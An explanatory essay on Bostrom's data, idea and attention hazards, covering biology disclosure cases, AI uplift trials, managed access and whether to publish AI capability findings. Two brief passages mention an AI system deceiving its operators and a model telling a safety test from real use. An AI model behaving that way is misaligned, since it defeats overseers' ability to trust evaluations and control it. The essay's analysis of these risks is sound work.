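# Data hazards and idea hazards in Bostrom's typology of information hazards

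## What are data hazards and idea hazards, and what else is in Bostrom's typology?

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone cause it. The genome of a lethal virus is one example, and a film's ending is a much milder one for somebody who hasn't seen it. The standard account, *Information Hazards* (2011) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, names more than thirty kinds. Two of them bear directly on whether to publish a dangerous finding. Data hazards come from spreading specific data, such as that genome or a weapon blueprint, while idea hazards come from spreading a general idea, even without a detailed specification.

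The difference matters when scientists decide what to publish. A scientist who finds something dangerous can often report the result and withhold the details. This is a sensible precaution if the danger lies in the details, but a much weaker one if a competent reader can work out what to do from the result alone.

### The definition and its limits

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe falls outside it, even if the report harms people. Bostrom also excludes speech that does harm as an act, such as a dictator's order to invade, even though the order transmits information. The paper catalogues harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Bostrom leaves policy for later, apart from a brief list of possible responses, including doing nothing. A 2009 draft, *Information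 Hazards*, has the same definitions and typology, so citations to either year refer to the same scheme.

Calling something an information hazard is therefore not, by itself, an argument for hiding it. *What are information hazards?*, an explainer from Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on risks to humanity's survival, tries to correct some loose use of the term. A hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can create one even if the technology later proves harmless. The potential harm may also be smaller than the good the same information does. The explainer's author doubts that Bostrom ever states this second point outright, but the wording of the definition supports it, and Bostrom does remark that a risky development need not be bad on balance. Whether a hazard is unwelcome also depends on point of view. A criminal in hiding faces an information hazard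 if a neighbour might tell the police where he is, but most other people would hope that the neighbour does.

### From idea to blueprint: the atomic bomb

Bostrom's two examples of a data hazard are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. His examples of an idea hazard are the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb and the idea of growing bacteria in a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. Each of these ideas fits into a sentence, and Bostrom claims that the sentence may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs. The preparation matters because a physics institute with a budget could base a research programme on the sentence about fission, while most people could do nothing with it.

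Bostrom adds that demonstrating that something is possible can make it likelier that others will try to replicate it and succeed. Convergence Analysis interprets this as part of idea hazard, because the demonstration conveys the true proposition that the thing can be done. Knowing this can greatly improve a project's chances, even though it includes no method. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that some weapon is physically possible, and a 50% chance that its own scientists would manage to build it if so. Its project has a 10% chance of success. If a rival then tests the weapon successfully, that chance rises to 50%, though the government has learned nothing about how to build it. After the test, its scientists would also take a failed experiment as a sign that they had made a mistake somewhere, rather than as a reason to give up. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a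 Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly warns biologists that demonstrating a weakness in practice, when a theoretical description would do, may compound the information hazard.

The atomic bomb shows the whole range from idea to data, because Soviet physicists had the general idea years before they received a detailed design. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb gives the sequence. The general idea was available from 1939, when physicists had explained nuclear fission and Soviet scientists, like others, were speculating about a chain reaction in uranium. Most experts thought any practical use was far off, and Soviet work stopped when the war reached the country in 1941. Soviet intelligence then obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin restarted the research in 1942 on a modest scale. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs,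 a physicist and spy at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August, Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme and told its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, that he could have anything he asked for. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Moscow had something close to a blueprint before the demonstration at Hiroshima, and the crash programme came after it. This order should not be given too much weight, because only two months separate the events and Hiroshima showed Stalin the bomb's political value as well as that it worked. The blueprint was also not enough by itself. Kurchatov's deputy and his colleagues checked everything in it because they could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable. The Soviet team had even less to copy for the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs's information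 turned out to be misleading, Holloway found no evidence of later leaks, and in 1953 the team tested a device built on a principle of its own.

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, agrees that Hiroshima showed an atomic bomb was possible, but argues that shortages of uranium and a ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. Neither the idea of a bomb nor a blueprint for one could relieve the uranium shortage, and an American-run trust held 97% of the world's known supply.

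A more direct test of how much an idea can help a prepared reader began in 1964, when the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear bomb from open literature alone. A third joined a year later, and they finished in 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a research library that has published newly declassified papers on this "Nth Country Experiment", quotes the physicists on their advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They had the benefit of "knowing that a bomb could be built" and of two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, so the experiment tested the idea, the demonstration and a good deal of public data together.

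It is uncertain whether the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that censors had blacked out the passages that would settle the question, and that in one surviving sentence the laboratory's reviewers report calculations that disagree with the team's. Papers released since then suggest that it would have worked, but they don't include the supporting calculations. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but much less of the understanding a builder needs. A paper design was also far from a bomb. The report estimated that the reactor and processing plants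 for the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus another $10 million a year to run.

The line between idea hazards and data hazards is not sharp. The claim that a plutonium bomb needs implosion (explosives that squeeze the core from all sides) is a general idea and simple to state, but it rests on data showing that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a high rate. The Smyth Report, the American government's public account of its atomic bomb project, helped Soviet scientists choose among possible routes to a bomb. Such guidance is more specific than a general idea but less detailed than a blueprint. It is probably better to treat the two kinds of hazard as ends of a scale and ask how much work a disclosure leaves for a particular reader.

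### Attention and the three remaining modes

Data and ideas are two of the paper's six "information transfer modes", the forms in which information is passed on. The third is attention. An attention hazard is the risk that comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known. Bostrom explains that this can help an adversary, who has to search through countless ways of doing harm, most of them poor, and investigating each one takes time and money. Suppose there are two hundred candidates, only one suits the adversary's means, and he can investigate four. If he chooses at random, he has a 2% chance of finding it. If experts on the other side publicly worry about ten, and the right one is among them, his chance rises to 40%. The experts have narrowed his search without disclosing any method, and the better they are at identifying their own side's worst weaknesses, the more useful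 their list is to him.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reproduces an April 1999 message about a book on biological weapons, which Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaida's leaders, wrote to a colleague. Al-Zawahiri explained that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make. The two men started a programme the next month. Its budget was only a few thousand dollars, so the episode is better evidence that public concern about a weapon can lead a group to pursue it than that this does great damage. It also counters the common argument that a discussion cannot do harm because everything in it is already public.

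Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A graver case occurred during the Second World War, when the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret bomb project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. It is hard to tell how much his letter mattered. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and the stolen British report reached Moscow by another route.

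The other three modes have less to do with weapons. A template hazard arises when people imitate a whole pattern of behaviour, often without noticing, as a child may do with a bad role model. A signaling hazard arises when an action reveals, or seems to reveal, something about the person who takes it. For example, able academics may avoid an important topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. An evocation hazard arises from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can trigger mental reactions that a dry account would not.

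### The second axis: kinds of harm

The modes describe how information travels. Bostrom then classifies hazards a second time, by the harm that follows, and arrives at six groups.

| Group of effects | Example of a hazard | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Enemy hazard | Spies obtain the plans of a new weapon, and the enemy builds it too |
| | Commitment hazard | In a game of chicken, a driver who can see the other car cannot credibly refuse to swerve |
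| Risks to social organization and markets | Information asymmetry hazard | Only sellers know which used cars are bad, so buyers offer too little for the good ones and their owners keep them |
| Risks of irrationality and error | Biasing hazard | A good score on a trivia quiz makes a conceited person more conceited |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Spoiler hazard | A relative hints at the result of a match that someone meant to watch later |
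| Risks from information technology systems | Information infrastructure misuse hazard | A state database works as designed, and a later government uses it against dissidents |
| Risks from development | Development hazard | Basic research in physics leads to nuclear weapons |

Any given hazard can be classified by both mode and effect, and sometimes fits several categories. A pathogen's genome is a data hazard by mode. By effect, it is an enemy hazard if the worry is that a particular hostile group will synthesize the organism, and a development hazard if the worry is that DNA synthesis is becoming so cheap and common that someone will misuse it or have an accident. Bostrom was already uneasy in 2009 that the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) later applied the concept to particular cases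 in biology. An example from AI is the idea that a language model gets better at mathematics if its developer rewards it for answers that a program can check. By mode, this is an idea hazard, if it is a hazard at all, because a competent team can write the code for itself. By effect, it is a competitiveness hazard for the company that thought of it first, an enemy hazard for a government that expects a hostile state to use it, and a development hazard for anyone who thinks that more capable models are dangerous whoever trains them.

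Bostrom's typology has more than two categories, but short summaries of the paper often reduce it to information that a malicious person uses against others and information that accidentally harms the person who learns it. This leaves out the cases that matter most for research. In the used-car market, buyers and sellers can both be harmed without anyone intending it, and an accident with a new technology can kill people who never learned anything about it. Such summaries also tend to list data and idea hazards as subtypes of the two categories, although they belong to a separate axis. Convergence Analysis has noticed a related error, the use of "information hazard" only for knowledge that hurts the knower.

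### Where AI stands, and why the enemy matters

Bostrom's table and text classify AI differently. The table lists "artificial intelligence hazard" under information technology systems, meaning a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication and much less from any machinery it initially controls. In the text, however, he mostly removes AI from that class. A virus that infects an AI's operating system would count as an information system hazard, but he considers the risks from intelligence itself too varied for the category to be illuminating. Like the risks of any other dangerous technology, they enter the typology chiefly as development hazards. Bostrom's draft has the same mismatch.

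The text is the better guide. An AI system that deceives its operators may be very dangerous, but not because someone learned a truth. The research from which its developers learned how to build it can be dangerous for that reason, so decisions about publication apply to the research.

The difference between an enemy hazard and a development hazard matters for those decisions. An enemy hazard is the risk that information strengthens an existing or potential enemy. Bostrom's example is the electromagnetic pulse weapon, which disables electronics. The United States depends on electronics more than its adversaries do, so the weapon's existence would favour them, and it might be wise for the United States not to pursue it. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, whoever holds them. A rough test is to imagine that only one's own side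 ever gets the technology. The hazard is an enemy hazard if the worry then disappears, but a development hazard if it remains because the technology is prone to severe accidents or almost anybody could abuse it. Bostrom admits that the boundary is vague and that one technology can pose both risks.

Enemy hazards and development hazards call for different precautions. Staying ahead of an enemy reduces an enemy hazard, and so does secrecy, to the extent that the secret holds. Neither does much about a development hazard, and staying ahead can make it worse. An AI company that shares a risky training method only with trusted partners keeps it from rivals, but if the resulting systems are unsafe in anyone's hands, sharing the method increases the number of places where something can go wrong. Bostrom gives a military example in which a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation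 of technology. If it invents faster, its lead stays the same, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they thought that Hitler might get the bomb first. Bostrom considers that belief reasonable at the time. The original enemy hazard ended once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose the war without one, but work on the American bomb continued. Richard Feynman, one of the project's scientists, later held that he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider at that point.

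## Does withholding the details help once the general idea is public?

Withholding the details helps against people who could follow instructions but couldn't work them out themselves. It does little against people who can work them out, and it can hamper scientists who would otherwise check the finding or prepare a defence. Biologists have faced this choice repeatedly since 2001, and the differences among four well-known cases show what determines whether withholding helps.

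### Four cases from biology

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus with one added gene had unexpectedly killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that a similar change might let smallpox escape its vaccine. The researchers published both the idea, that such a change can defeat a vaccine, and the data, the details of how they made it. Leaving out the methods would probably have kept little from a competent virologist, because the dangerous part can be stated in one sentence.

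The arguments that followed were mostly about the idea. Lewis and colleagues recount that another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If it was predictable, a capable adversary would have learned little from the paper. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another team might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the danger. Some experts also thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

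The general idea behind the H5N1 bird flu experiments was public before any journal had printed it. The virus had not evolved to spread reliably between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made it contagious between mammals in the laboratory. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The remaining argument was over the data, meaning the exact genetic changes.

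*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) describes how an American biosecurity advisory board asked for versions of two papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The scientists and the journals' editors agreed on the condition, among others, that the government find a way to share the missing details with those who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting then favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical plan for limiting access. After looking at revised manuscripts and new evidence, the board reversed its position by a majority, and the papers appeared in 2012.

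In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board, stress a legal obstacle to redaction. Under American policy since 1985, fundamental research is either open or classified, with nothing in between, and classifying work from an open laboratory was impractical. Because nobody carried out the redaction, the H5N1 case is poor evidence on whether redaction works. It does show one drawback redaction would have had. People monitoring bird flu had a use for the list of mutations in Fouchier's virus, because all of them already occurred in natural strains, though not together in one strain.

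In the third case, the journal did withhold the data. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, "type H", that the available treatments could not neutralize. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the finding but, at Arnon's request, left out the toxin's genetic sequence. The public knew that such a toxin existed but did not have the data that might help someone make it.

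Arnon also held back the bacterium. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Outside specialists could not check whether the toxin was new, and one of them, Andreas Rummel, said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests. Concern eased once the CDC had the strain. By December 2014, its experiments on mice had shown that the current antitoxin gave protection (NPR, 2014). CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the lead scientist's guess that the results differed because the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin that may have been less potent. Government scientists released the sequence that same month.

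The precaution kept the sequence out of public view for fourteen months. The toxin turned out to be much less dangerous than Arnon's team had thought, and earlier sharing would probably have revealed this sooner. Paul Keim, a former chair of the advisory board, approved of the journal's redaction but argued that other laboratories should have had the strain earlier and could have received the sequence confidentially, under a legal agreement. To stop scientists from using secrecy against their rivals, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the restriction expire on a set date.

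The team that assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA published its method instead of withholding it. Synthetic biologists already knew the general idea, because others had assembled far larger genomes. But Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that most people would not have connected that earlier work with dangerous viruses until news articles did so explicitly. So the horsepox paper gave specialists data, and the press coverage created an attention hazard by pointing out the connection to everyone else.

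Esvelt suggests that the team could have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning the virus's origin, or demonstrated the technique on a virus of similar size with no deadly relative. Either choice would have obscured the dangerous idea, which a conventional redaction of the methods would have left visible. Outside advisers might have proposed such a plan before the experiment, but the team had little obligation to consult them. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, a pharmaceutical company paid for the work, so American policies for government-funded research did not cover it.

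### Which piece of the puzzle is missing

Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists try to anticipate hazards before they do the work, consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones relative to the good. Early planning would have made a difference with H5N1, where the board took up the question only after Fouchier had announced his result.

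They judge how much a disclosure helps by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece can be a widely useful technique or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down, as well as a sequence or an experimental result. They therefore rate the mousepox finding as more serious than the botulinum sequence. The mousepox insight was a large piece of a puzzle whose solution could threaten civilization, while someone with the toxin's sequence would still have to do most of the work of making a weapon, and that weapon would be less destructive.

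An idea can also be crucial to one adversary and useless to another. If the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated, scientists can share easily discovered hazards widely, since such people probably know them already. If they are many and unsophisticated, even an easy insight may be one that most of them would never reach alone. A point that is obvious to experts may therefore still be unsafe to publicize.

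Someone trying to cause harm may need materials as well as information. Esvelt notes that most groups able to assemble DNA cannot make its chemical building blocks and have to buy them, so he wants suppliers to screen every order. In 2018, about a fifth of the market went unscreened. Good screening would give some protection even after both the idea and the data were public.

### Who gains from an insight, from code and from a trained model

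Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turn similar reasoning into a framework for AI research, based on whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends largely on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another. It also depends on whether they can understand and apply what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, everything gets published, so a researcher should ask which decision would be best for the whole field to adopt.

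Defenders benefit only if the publication tells them something new and an effective defence is possible and affordable. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch in weeks and distribute it automatically, but many misuses of AI do not. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and no patch can remove that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications will help misuse more than protection. Their framework deals with deliberate misuse and leaves out harm from faster AI progress.

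Publication makes the most difference to people in what has been called a "Goldilocks zone": able to use a finding, but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable teams that had not quite reached it themselves. Code helps those teams little, because they could write it from the paper, but it helps less skilled teams a lot. The trained model's weights, the numbers it learned from its data, matter most to people who cannot afford the computing power to train their own model. "The details" can therefore mean several things, and withholding each one stops different people.

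The best-known test of withholding details in AI is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text-generating model. In February 2019 the company announced the model but did not immediately share the weights of its larger versions, for fear that people would mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily replicate the model, and that withholding part of the work was therefore futile.

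The replication proves somewhat less than that. The two students who did it were skilled and in the Goldilocks zone, so their success is little evidence of what a spammer with no training in machine learning could do. But they also published their copy, so the spammer no longer needed to replicate anything. Withholding the weights protects only until someone capable releases a copy, and the delay helps only if defenders use it. State propagandists may have been able to build such a model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that one should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

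### An invented example

One can estimate how many capable actors a publication adds by multiplying the number of potential misusers in each group by the chance that they could apply the finding and the chance that they would not have had it anyway.

| Group | Number | Chance of not having it anyway | Chance of applying the idea alone | Chance of applying idea plus data | Added by the idea alone | Added by idea plus data |
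|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Middling actors | 100 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 28.5 | 66.5 |
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | | | | 30.3 | 78.3 |

Publishing the idea but withholding the data prevents 48 of the 78.3, and 38 of those 48 are middling actors. The experts don't affect the comparison, since they can fill in the details themselves.

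Suppose an AI system helps the middling group work out the missing details, so that its chance of applying the idea alone rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The idea alone then adds 68.3 capable actors, and withholding the data prevents only another 10, all of them novices. AI could also have the opposite effect. If it made novices twice as good at following details they already had, the data would add 20 novices instead of 10, and there would be more reason to withhold it. The case for withholding the data therefore depends on whether AI is better at supplying the missing information or at helping people use it.

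The sum leaves out defenders, whose lack of data was the main problem in the botulinum case. It also counts every capable actor equally, though a single one might be enough to start a pandemic.

### Is AI closing the gap?

The largest laboratory test so far is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received the genetic sequences they needed but no written methods, so the trial shows more about whether AI can supply know-how than about whether it can replace a withheld sequence.

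Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no benefit from AI, but it is weak evidence against one, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through the tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

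The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and much of what the novices lacked was probably easier to learn by watching than by reading.

AI does far better on tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not making full use of them. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

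A middling actor needs this kind of knowledge to get from an idea to the details, so these results suggest that the gap is closing. The laboratory trial does not contradict them, because its participants were novices, who had trouble spotting wrong answers or knowing what to ask next. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why trained researchers seem to gain more from AI. Neither study measured the middling group directly. The trial's models are well over a year old, and stronger ones have replaced them. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was a weak point in the trial. It would be imprudent to assume that the 0.3 in the example will stay the same.

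### Managed access

Managed access means giving sensitive material only to vetted people while the general result is public. This is close to what Keim wanted for the botulinum sequence, and an October 2025 paper in *Science* on DNA-synthesis screening and AI protein design used this approach. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. The researchers sorted their data and code into tiers by potential hazard and left them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure promise.

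The arrangement, which an endowment funds, also provides for declassification once the risks subside and for another trusted organization to take over if the current one closes. Microsoft, whose researchers helped design the scheme, believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The scheme gives qualified scientists a way to check the work, which outside specialists lacked when Arnon's team published its finding. It cannot stop a skilled outsider from reconstructing the rest from the published result, so AI could weaken it as it could any other way of withholding data.

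Other proposals would extend the approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would set levels of access according to how risky a tool is and how well its users can show that they are legitimate. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to protect certain biological data much as hospitals protect health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The controls would cover only the narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse, leaving most data open. Part of the aim is to limit what AI models can learn, since a model trained without the dangerous data should be less able to supply it.

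That band may not be narrow. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would stop a model from making risky predictions without also stopping the related beneficial ones. For instance, predicting whether a virus will become more virulent is closely tied to predicting whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine will be harmless. On this view, the main option is to exclude large amounts of data from training, which would hinder useful research much more.

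## Should findings about what AI systems can do be published?

A capability insight is a finding about what AI systems can do or how to make them do more. Some are measurements, such as the share of day-long programming tasks that a model completes. Others are methods, such as a training technique that raises that share. Publishing a measurement can warn people without showing anyone how to build a stronger model. Methods do help developers build stronger models, and publishing them warns almost nobody else.

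In practice, data hazards and idea hazards overlap. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Testers have to build a good agent around a model to learn what it can do as an agent, so a full account of the test also shows readers how to build that agent.

Methods and measurements are both mainly idea and attention hazards. A method can help a competent team even without the code. A measurement shows readers that something is possible and which of many projects is worth their time, even though it gives no instructions.

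Misuse is one possible harm of publication. A report that a model can find serious software flaws may prompt a criminal to use it for that purpose. AI-safety researchers also fear a development hazard, in which publication brings very powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them.

### The case for restraint

A striking result makes rivals more willing to fund the same approach, as a successful weapons test does. It may also show investors a potential product. A detailed account of where models fail gives researchers a list of things to fix.

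A company might accept these drawbacks to stay ahead of less careful rivals, but faster research may not gain it time because, as in Bostrom's military example, leakage may grow with the lead. Suppose a rival does no research of its own and each year copies a quarter of the discoveries it lacks. If the leader makes one discovery a year, the gap settles at four discoveries, since the rival then copies one a year. If the leader makes two a year, the gap settles at eight. The rival still reaches each point four years after the leader, and both sides advance twice as fast. Bostrom adds that a leader may eventually run out of things to discover, and then everyone else catches up. All this depends on how leaks work, and a leader that can keep its secrets does gain time.

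Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as several separate choices. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, unless it reveals too much about other things. Openness about algorithms and code worries him more. He expects it to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, but it would bring competitors closer together, since only computing power and data would then separate them. If the last piece of safety work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system works, a developer with a narrow lead may lose it to a competitor that skips that work. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem.

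Bostrom thinks openness about AI capabilities has mixed effects. It helps outsiders prepare and lets a government see when to step in, but it may also intensify the race to develop AI. Publishing ideas long before the critical stage of AI development does less harm, because they would probably have spread by then anyway.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when competing teams know each other's capabilities. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.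 At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams, making capabilities public can increase risk, which they call an information hazard. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, where μ sets how much capability counts, the model's formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.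 When capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close. Armstrong and colleagues also find an exception when enmity is low and capability counts for less. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but 42% if both are public.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that assumption with an element of luck. For two states whose capability minus safety comes to k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

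exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. When m is low, luck matters a great deal and cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals stay careful. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is more dangerous for each state to know only its own capability, until m is so low that both conditions are safe.

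The two models disagree because the older one assumes that the better performer always wins. As m grows without limit, the newer model approaches that assumption and reproduces the older result. Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow the loser of the race to cause a disaster, but this raises the danger regardless of what the states know, so it does not explain the disagreement.

Their historical cases include one race that secrecy made worse and one that a public demonstration sped up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with 40 of its own. The second case is the Soviet satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, after which the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months.

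Nobody has a good measure of how decisive AI competition is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which suggests that revealing capabilities becomes riskier as progress becomes more predictable. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that public knowledge helps at least in the early, uncertain stages, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. Both models assume that competitors know how dangerous their choices are. Real developers and governments may badly misjudge the danger, and correcting those misjudgments is the main benefit that advocates of publication expect.

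### Christiano's case for sharing measurements

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described that benefit in 2023. A team there, which later became METR, was testing how well language models work as agents. Christiano wanted the team to share its tests, the results, descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and any small design improvements that were hard to leave out.

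Christiano argued that a company that underestimates its model will guard it too loosely, or may trust a safety test without realizing that the model can tell the test from real use. Governments respond mainly to what AI has been shown to do. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

He accepted that publication speeds up progress but thought it did less harm than many people feared. He argued that the people pushing hardest to advance AI work with the models every day, so they learn the least from published tests. They are also short of computing power and trained staff, and more enthusiasm would do little to relieve either shortage. Many ideas would be discovered without publication anyway. Within two months of the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, several people independently found that it did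 better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning first.

Christiano also argued that some of the lost time comes back. If researchers make the easy improvements to agents now, fewer will be left to make when investment rises, so later progress will be slower. He guessed that one day of acceleration now would return about half a day later. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because there will be more powerful systems to study and more people studying the risks. With these numbers, the loss and the gain cancel out. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days returned, which would put the net effect between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8 days, measured in today's days.

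He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration, but called this a wild guess.

Of Christiano's claims, the half-day estimate has probably held up worst. He noted that such a return is impossible for AI progress as a whole, since speeding up everything by a day brings everything a day sooner. The estimate applies to neglected areas, where investment has room to grow. Agents have since become a major focus of research, so by his own reasoning, accelerating them by a day now returns less. His argument about surprise doesn't depend on the estimate and is the better reason to publish measurements, but it gives little support to publishing methods.

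### How agents turned out

Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe form of powerful AI, which gave him another reason not to fear faster progress on them. They break a task into steps that people can read, and each step is based on the model's prediction of what a person would do or approve. Better agents also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model.

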